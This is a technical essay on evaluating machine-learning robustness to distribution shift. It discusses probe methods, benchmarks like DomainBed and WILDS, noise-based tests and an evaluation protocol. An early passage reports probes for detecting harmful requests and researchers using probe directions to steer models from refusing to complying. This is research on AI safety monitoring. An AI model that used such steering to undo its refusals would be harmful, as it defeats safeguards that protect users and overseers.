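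Their method, CARE, uses a label for each prompt's style, or environment. It learns one direction w₀ that all environments share, and for each environment z an extra direction w_z at right angles to it. Both have length 1. For activations h, the score is

w₀ᵀh + w_zᵀh + constant

Training fits both parts jointly. An added loss term trains each extra direction to predict the label by itself, and an optional penalty, such as the one in V-REx, keeps the shared direction's performance similar across environments. At test time, the user can keep both parts or use only the shared direction.

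The table shows accuracy for harmful requests in Gemma-2B and for a grammar task in Ministral-3B. In the grammar task, the probe had to tell singular subjects from plural ones, and sentence complexity was the misleading clue.

| Method | Harm: same | Harm: removed | Harm: reversed | Grammar: same | Grammar: removed | Grammar: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between class averages | 94.7 | 69.3 | 44.0 | 93.3 | 50.0 | 6.0 |
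| Logistic regression | 94.5 | 70.8 | 46.5 | 92.9 | 50.5 | 7.2 |
| V-REx | 94.5 | 71.1 | 47.0 | 92.6 | 50.6 | 7.8 |
| CARE, shared direction | 91.0 | 86.8 | 81.5 | 99.0 | 89.7 | 79.4 |
| CARE, both parts | 96.7 | 70.4 | 43.4 | 93.3 | 50.0 | 6.1 |

On the grammar task, the ordinary probes detected almost nothing but sentence complexity. As with the dogs on grass and cats on sofas, spread-scaled noise probably wouldn't have solved this. The 5% of examples that broke the pattern did show which feature to trust, and CARE used them much more effectively than V-REx, which had the same labels.

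Joint training seems important. A version of CARE that learned the shared direction first and the extra directions afterwards did no better than V-REx. But CARE also fixes the length of its directions during training, which could account for part of the gain.

In 28 of 30 combinations of task, model, layer and test set, one of the two forms of CARE was significantly more accurate than every other method. This count slightly overstates CARE's advantage, because a developer has to choose between the forms in advance, and using both parts reintroduced the misleading clue in the table's examples. Some gains were also too small to make the probe useful. When the correlation was reversed for harmful requests in a middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B, logistic regression had 37.2% accuracy and CARE's shared direction had 51.5%, about the same as guessing.

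Karlekar and colleagues also used the directions to change what the models wrote, for example from refusing a request to complying with it. CARE had the strongest effect in 19 of the 30 cases, and the difference between class averages did in the other 11. In one GPT-2 layer, the difference between class averages changed the model's grammar most effectively under the reversed correlation, even though it classified only 6% of the sentences correctly. A direction's effect on a model's behaviour is therefore poor evidence that it measures the intended concept.

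The shared direction also helped with data that differed from the training set in other ways. In a task about toxic statements, which tested social groups absent from training, it was the most accurate method for 11 of 15 combinations of model layer and group. On 400 prompts from WildGuard, a separate safety dataset, it identified harmful requests with 79.7% accuracy, compared with 66.5% for the next best method. WildGuard has the same two styles of prompt as the training data, direct and disguised, so it did not test a new kind of disguise.

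## How can robustness to unknown shifts be measured?

Anyone who builds a test set has already thought of the shift in it. Once they publish the test set, other researchers can tune their methods to that shift, even unintentionally. A test can therefore measure robustness to a shift that a method's developers didn't use, but not to one that nobody has imagined.

A robustness score always depends on the directions and sizes of the shifts in the test, and better tests can't remove that dependence. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible without some information about the shift. They also give an example in which the error of ordinary training grows in proportion to the distance between the training and target distributions. The main ways of measuring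 robustness differ in how they choose which shifts to test.

### Leave-one-domain-out testing

In leave-one-domain-out testing, researchers train on all domains but one, test on the one they left out, and repeat until every domain has been the target. PACS gives four results, which they average. These results measure robustness only to the differences between the domains someone chose to collect, not to other shifts, such as a change of camera angle in PACS.

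Training also involves choices, such as the learning rate, the amount of noise and when to stop. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued in 2020 that a domain generalization method is incomplete without a rule for making these choices. DomainBed, their test suite, launched with seven datasets, nine methods and three such rules:

- Hold back some images from each source domain and choose the settings that do best on them.
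- Leave out one source domain at a time and choose the settings that do best on the omitted domains.
- Choose the settings that do best on images from the target domain.

The third rule leaks information about the target. Suppose 20 settings are equally good on average over all possible targets, but their accuracy on sketches varies with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of the 20 will typically be about 1.9 points above their average on sketches. The network trained with that setting really is better at sketches, but a developer without sketches couldn't have picked it. The advantage also grows with the number of settings tried, and with five it would be about 1.2 points. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognizing human activities from sensor data, reports results with target-based selection but does not treat it as a valid way to compare methods.

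*Moment Alignment* (2025) defends the third rule because practitioners are unlikely to deploy a model without trying it on at least a little target data. That is reasonable for a hospital that plans to adopt a model from elsewhere, but it doesn't apply to unforeseen shifts. For example, nobody could have tested the Epic Sepsis Model on COVID-19 patients before the pandemic.

The first rule avoids the leak but may result in too little noise, because noise that helps with sketches can slightly reduce accuracy on familiar styles. The second rule is closer to the real task, but each trial network trains on one fewer domain, which leaves only two in PACS.

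Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ordinary training, carefully implemented, matched the best methods of the time on all seven datasets they tested. They argued that earlier comparisons were unreliable because they used inconsistent datasets, networks and model selection rules.

Their protocol is still in general use in 2026. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* holds back 20% of each source domain for selection, and *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) uses 20 splits of the source data, with three runs on each. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) applies the same idea to classifiers that detect malicious prompts, leaving out one dataset at a time.

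Even when researchers select models on source data, test results can gradually influence their methods, because they keep the ideas that happened to work on PACS. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) takes a useful precaution against this. Its method was developed on PACS, and most of it was fixed before it was evaluated in 360 runs on two other datasets. The paper describes comparisons as exploratory if they depend on a choice that wasn't fixed beforehand.

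### A stronger baseline

Cappio Borlino, D'Innocente and Tommasi (2021), in *Rethinking Domain Generalization Baselines*, found another way in which comparisons can mislead. They first trained an AdaIN style-transfer network on the source domains. While training a ResNet-18 classifier on PACS, they then used it to redraw 90% of the images in the style of another image from the same batch. They added this augmentation both to ordinary training and to four specialized methods:

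- Rotation also trains the network to recognize how far an image has been turned.
- DG-MMLD groups images into clusters and makes their representations more alike.
- Epi-FCR trains each half of the network with a partner that is badly suited to the current domain.
- DDAIG learns to alter images so that a classifier can't identify their domain.

The table shows average accuracy on PACS over three runs.

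| Method | Flips and crops only (%) | With style transfer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.5 | 84.3 |
| Rotation | 80.6 | 83.8 |
| DG-MMLD | 81.8 | 82.7 |
| Epi-FCR | 81.5 | 82.2 |
| DDAIG | 79.7 | 83.6 |

All four methods beat ordinary training without style transfer, but none do with it. The result was similar on Office-Home, although the differences were smaller. With the older network AlexNet, only Rotation stayed ahead, by 0.3 points. Cappio Borlino and colleagues kept each method's original settings when they added style transfer, so retuning might have restored some of the advantage.

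DSU reached 84.1% on PACS with the same type of network, slightly less than ordinary training with style transfer, though the training set-ups differ. Style transfer also needs tuning. Cappio Borlino and colleagues redrew 90% of the images for PACS but only 10% for Office-Home, and a developer without target data would have to choose between such values.

Simple baselines remain strong in more recent work, as AutoAugment's results in Jeon and colleagues' 2025 comparison showed.

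### Naturally occurring shifts

Koh and colleagues published WILDS in 2021 to test models on shifts that arise in real use. It includes the tissue slides (Camelyon17) and satellite images (FMoW) from the XDomainMix comparison, as well as photographs of animals taken at different camera locations.

The shifts in WILDS and similar benchmarks occurred naturally, so they are better evidence about deployment than artificial blur. However, it is hard to tell why a model fails on them, because a new hospital, for example, may have a different scanner, different patients and different labelling habits all at once. *From Phase Transition to Systemic Failure* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism. WILDS also covers only places that collected and shared their data, which may exclude the hospitals least like the rest.

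In 2026 researchers still use parts of WILDS, often as an additional test. For example, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* uses the WILDS camera-trap photographs in addition to the DomainBed datasets. For language models, *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) measures natural changes in users' prompts after deployment.

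### Robustness beyond the trend

A model can do better on shifted data simply because it is more accurate in general. Across many models, accuracy on shifted data rises roughly linearly with accuracy on familiar data, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. Taori and colleagues (2020) therefore defined *effective robustness* as the amount by which a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what this trend predicts. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses the same term for accuracy on shifted data divided by accuracy on familiar data.

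Suppose the trend for ordinary models is

shifted accuracy = 1.2 × familiar accuracy − 40

with both accuracies in percent. The two definitions then give different results for these three models:

| Model | Familiar (%) | Shifted (%) | Points above the trend | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 56 | 0 | 0.70 |
| B | 85 | 62 | 0 | 0.73 |
| C | 80 | 60 | 4 | 0.75 |

Model B has a higher ratio than model A, but it is only as robust as its accuracy on familiar data would predict. Model C is more robust than A by either definition. The two definitions always rank two models in the same order when the models are equally accurate on familiar data, so *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* mostly compares models whose accuracy on that data is equal or nearly equal.

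The gap between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data is a worse guide, because a model that gets 40% right on both has no gap. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) warns that choosing the model with the smallest gap can mean picking one that is less accurate on both.

The link between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy under shift still holds for many newer models. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tested a family of vision transformers on increasingly strong image changes. Larger models were more accurate on the shifted images, but the correlation with size was −0.36 after controlling for accuracy on familiar images. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine models pretrained to make predictions from tables. Those pretrained on real data did best under shift, but they lost about as much accuracy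 as those pretrained on synthetic data, so their lead probably came from fitting familiar data better.

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) applies the same correction to pairs of shifted test sets. It removes the part of each score that performance on familiar data predicts, then correlates what remains. Without the correction, two test sets could seem to measure a common kind of robustness when both mainly measure general ability.

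DSU's results on PACS don't include accuracy on held-out images from the source styles, so they can't show where DSU falls relative to such a trend.

### Adding noise at test time

An easier test adds noise to the test data in proportion to each feature's standard deviation, which avoids collecting data from a new domain. Three papers from 2026 use versions of this idea but measure quite different things.

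*Sparse-by-Design Cross-Modality Prediction* (Cenacchi, 2026) adds noise of 5%, 10% or 20% of each feature's standard deviation. Training doesn't include this noise, so no model has an advantage from having seen it. The robustness score averages results from these three conditions and nine others, in which features are missing, rounded or deleted in blocks, so a model could score well despite doing poorly on noise.

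At 20%, the noise raises each feature's standard deviation by only 2%, but it can strongly disturb the relation between features. If two features have the same standard deviation and a correlation of 0.99, independent noise of this size more than doubles the standard deviation of their difference.

Cenacchi's results are hard to interpret. In one set of tests on graph data, the average accuracy of four ordinary models under all 12 conditions is within 0.03 percentage points of their normal accuracy, although one condition removes half of the features. For a text classifier with an average accuracy of 94%, the lowest accuracy for any random seed is listed as 17%. These tables may contain errors, so the paper is more useful as an example of a protocol than as evidence about particular models.

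In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) use noise to check whether explanations of a prediction still rank the input features in the same order, though a stable explanation doesn't show that the prediction is still correct. They scale the noise to the spread of the test data, not the training data. The two spreads are nearly the same in their experiments because they split each dataset at random, but they could differ after a real shift. A test set that varied twice as much would get twice the noise.

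Yan and colleagues tested a much larger change on graph neural networks, which combine the features of each point in a graph with those of its neighbours. The training data had 500 points with six features each, and the label was a weighted sum of a point's own features plus a little noise. In the test data, they moved the average of the features by about five standard deviations and rescaled their covariance, but kept the same rule for the labels. Mean squared error rose to between 48 and 316 times its normal value.

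A simpler model could handle this covariate shift. The label depends linearly on the six features, so ordinary linear regression would estimate the weights accurately from 500 points and have almost the same error after the shift. The experiment therefore shows that these networks extrapolate badly even when the training data contain enough information to extrapolate well. Zero-mean noise might never reveal this, because it doesn't move the average of the data.

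### Training and testing with the same noise

Testing a model on noise is circular if the model was trained with the same noise. Training minimized the same error that the test measures, so the method should outperform others whether or not it helps with any real shift.

The gene example from the section on guarantees shows how misleading this can be. In its second version, X = A + H + ε_X and Y = X − 2H + ε_Y, where A is the experimental batch and H is a hidden gene. If a test adds noise with the same spread as X to X and leaves Y unchanged, a model with coefficient b has an expected squared error of 4 − 2b + 6b². The table compares this with the error when a new batch really shifts X, with a squared shift of 25.

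| Training | Coefficient | Error in the noise test | Error after the real shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of one spread | 0.17 | 3.83 | 20.42 |
| Least squares | 0.33 | 4.00 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 0.71 | 5.63 | 6.06 |
| Causal coefficient | 1.00 | 8.00 | 5.00 |

The noise test ranks the four models in the opposite order from the real shift. Models with small coefficients score better on it because the noise doesn't change Y the way a real shift would.

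The noise test correctly measures robustness to measurement error of that size. It can also catch mistakes in the code, since a method that fails under its own training noise probably isn't working as intended. To learn more, a developer can test with a different kind of noise from the one used in training. For example, if the model trained with independent noise, the developer could add the same offset to every test example, or add noise that moves many channels together.

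### Withholding the tail of the data

Researchers can also create a shift from real data by keeping unusual examples out of training. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) did this in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* with about 45,000 driving scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The task is to predict where vehicles and other road users will go next. They measured some characteristic of every scene, then withheld the scenes at one extreme for testing.

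They made three tests in this way:

- BackgroundAgents withholds the 15% of scenes with the most road users that don't affect the car, and removes those road users at test time.
- EgoSafeShift withholds the 15% of scenes with the highest scores for safety relevance, such as those in which several vehicles cross the car's path.
- Environments groups road layouts into clusters and withholds the most distinct clusters, which turn out to be mostly long, straight roads.

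The test sets share at most 9% of their scenes with one another. In the three tests, the models' average error in final position was 21%, 11% and 13% higher on test scenes than on validation scenes. With a random split, it was less than 1% higher.

This increase may not all come from unfamiliarity, because a busy junction can be harder to predict even for a model trained on many of them. To separate unfamiliarity from difficulty, one could train another model on a random sample that includes such scenes, then test both models on the same withheld scenes. Navarro and colleagues also trained each model only once per test, so the small differences they found between models could be due to chance.

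Two scores summarize the results. *Quality* compares a model's errors with those of a simple model that uses only the car's own past path. *Stability* compares them with the model's own errors under a random split. Both scores combine familiar and withheld scenes, which can hide a decline on the withheld ones. On EgoSafeShift, the final-position error of the model Wayformer was 11% higher on withheld scenes than on familiar ones. Its stability on that measure still works out to 1.04, where 1 means no decline and higher is better, because removing the difficult scenes from training and validation had made the familiar scenes easier. Averaged over the three tests, the simple model has the best stability and the worst quality.

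Withholding a tail is a fairly favourable test for spread-scaled noise, because the withheld examples differ from the training examples in a direction in which the training examples already vary. Suppose a channel tracks the characteristic and follows a bell curve. If the top 15% of examples are withheld, their average on that channel is about 2.3 standard deviations of the training data above the training average. The test can't measure robustness to shifts in a direction that is absent from the whole dataset.

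### Checking a simulated shift against a real one

Few studies check whether a simulated shift resembles the one it stands for. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Tabular Representation Corrector*, attempt this check for models that make predictions from tables. They replace some of the values in an example with values drawn from the same columns of the training data and record how the model's representation of the example changes. They train a small network to estimate that change so it can later subtract similar changes from the representations of unaltered examples.

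To test the estimates, Ye and colleagues trained the same model for half the usual time and for the full time. They compared the estimates with the difference between the model's two representations of each example, which they treated as the real shift. On three datasets, their correction reduced that difference by 6% to 45% for a basic network and by 63% to 65% for a transformer.

The inputs are identical in both cases, and only the amount of training differs. The result therefore shows that randomly replacing values can imitate some effects of insufficient training, but not that it can imitate data from a new hospital or a new group of customers. A simpler correction, such as moving every representation towards the average, would also be a useful comparison.

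The same kind of check would work better with data from a domain that arrived after training. A developer could measure how the new domain moves the representations and see how often the simulated noise moves them by a similar amount in a similar direction.

### A protocol for spread-scaled noise

Suppose a developer wants to know whether noise scaled to the spread of the training data helps a ResNet-18 handle unfamiliar images. They can reasonably develop the method on PACS, as long as the final evidence comes from other data.

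The developer would train five versions of the network, with the same batch size and number of steps:

1. Ordinary training.
2. Ordinary training with style transfer.
3. Fixed noise on the feature statistics.
4. Noise scaled to the training spread, as in DSU.
5. Noise scaled to the spread within each style, multiplied so that the total amount is the same as in version 4.

Versions 3 to 5 would add noise at the same layers and equally often. Version 3 tests the effect of noise without information about the spread, but this noise may also harm channels that vary little, as in DSU's ablations. Version 5 largely avoids that problem because it still scales each channel's noise in proportion to a measured spread. If version 4 beats version 5, the differences between styles probably contain useful information about new styles.

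The developer would then choose settings by leaving out one source style at a time. PACS has six possible pairs of training styles. For a network trained on one pair, either of the two remaining styles can be used for validation while the other is the target. Trying 20 settings for each of the five versions therefore requires training 6 × 20 × 5 = 600 networks. Training with the chosen settings on three styles, using ten random seeds for each version and target, adds another 200.

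After that, the developer would freeze the method and the selection rule and test them on several other shifts, such as a withheld tail, a new hospital and a new camera location, looking at each set of test results only once. For each test, the developer should also report accuracy on familiar data, to show whether a gain on shifted data is larger than the usual trend between the two accuracies would predict.

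Before looking at any accuracies, the developer should grade each shift by how closely the noise can imitate it, for instance with the minimal sample distance. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026), a study of driving, instead counts how many factors have changed, such as the time of day and the weather. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) grades image distortions by how much they lower human accuracy. These two measures are easier to understand than the minimal sample distance, but how hard a shift is for people may not match how close it is to the noise. If scaled noise works by imitating shifts, its lead over fixed noise should be largest for the shifts closest to the noise. A similar lead at every distance would suggest that scaled noise works through general regularization.

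A separate test should change which feature predicts the label. In the example of dogs on grass and cats on sofas, the background could match the animal in 95% of training images and in 95%, 50% and 5% of images in three test sets. The developer should run this test once with animals that are harder to recognize than their backgrounds and once with animals that are easier, because in the two-feature example spread-scaled noise helped in the first case and hurt in the second.

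Results for the three test sets should be reported separately. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) shows why with coloured digits. Standard methods did well on two domains where colour predicted the label in the usual direction, but badly on a third where the relation was reversed. Adding another domain with the usual relation didn't close the gap, but adding one with a reversed relation brought the worst result much closer to the others. The reversed images must therefore stay out of training, or the test will no longer measure robustness to an unfamiliar relation.

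Finally, the results need two kinds of error bar. The first shows chance variation between training runs. In the MixStyle experiments, accuracy on each style varies by 0.6 points from run to run. With that much variation and ten runs per version, the difference between two four-style averages has a standard error of about 0.13 points, which is small enough to detect a difference of about 0.4 points reliably.

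The second describes how much the gain varies from one shift to another. On PACS, DSU's effect ranged from a loss of 0.6 points on photographs to a gain of 9.3 on art paintings. If these four styles were a random sample of possible styles, the 95% confidence interval for the average gain on a new style would run from about −2.5 to +12.8 points. Even this interval understates the uncertainty, because the four styles were chosen by people rather than sampled at random, and the training sets overlap. Running more seeds would hardly narrow the interval, so the developer would need to test on more shifts to do so.
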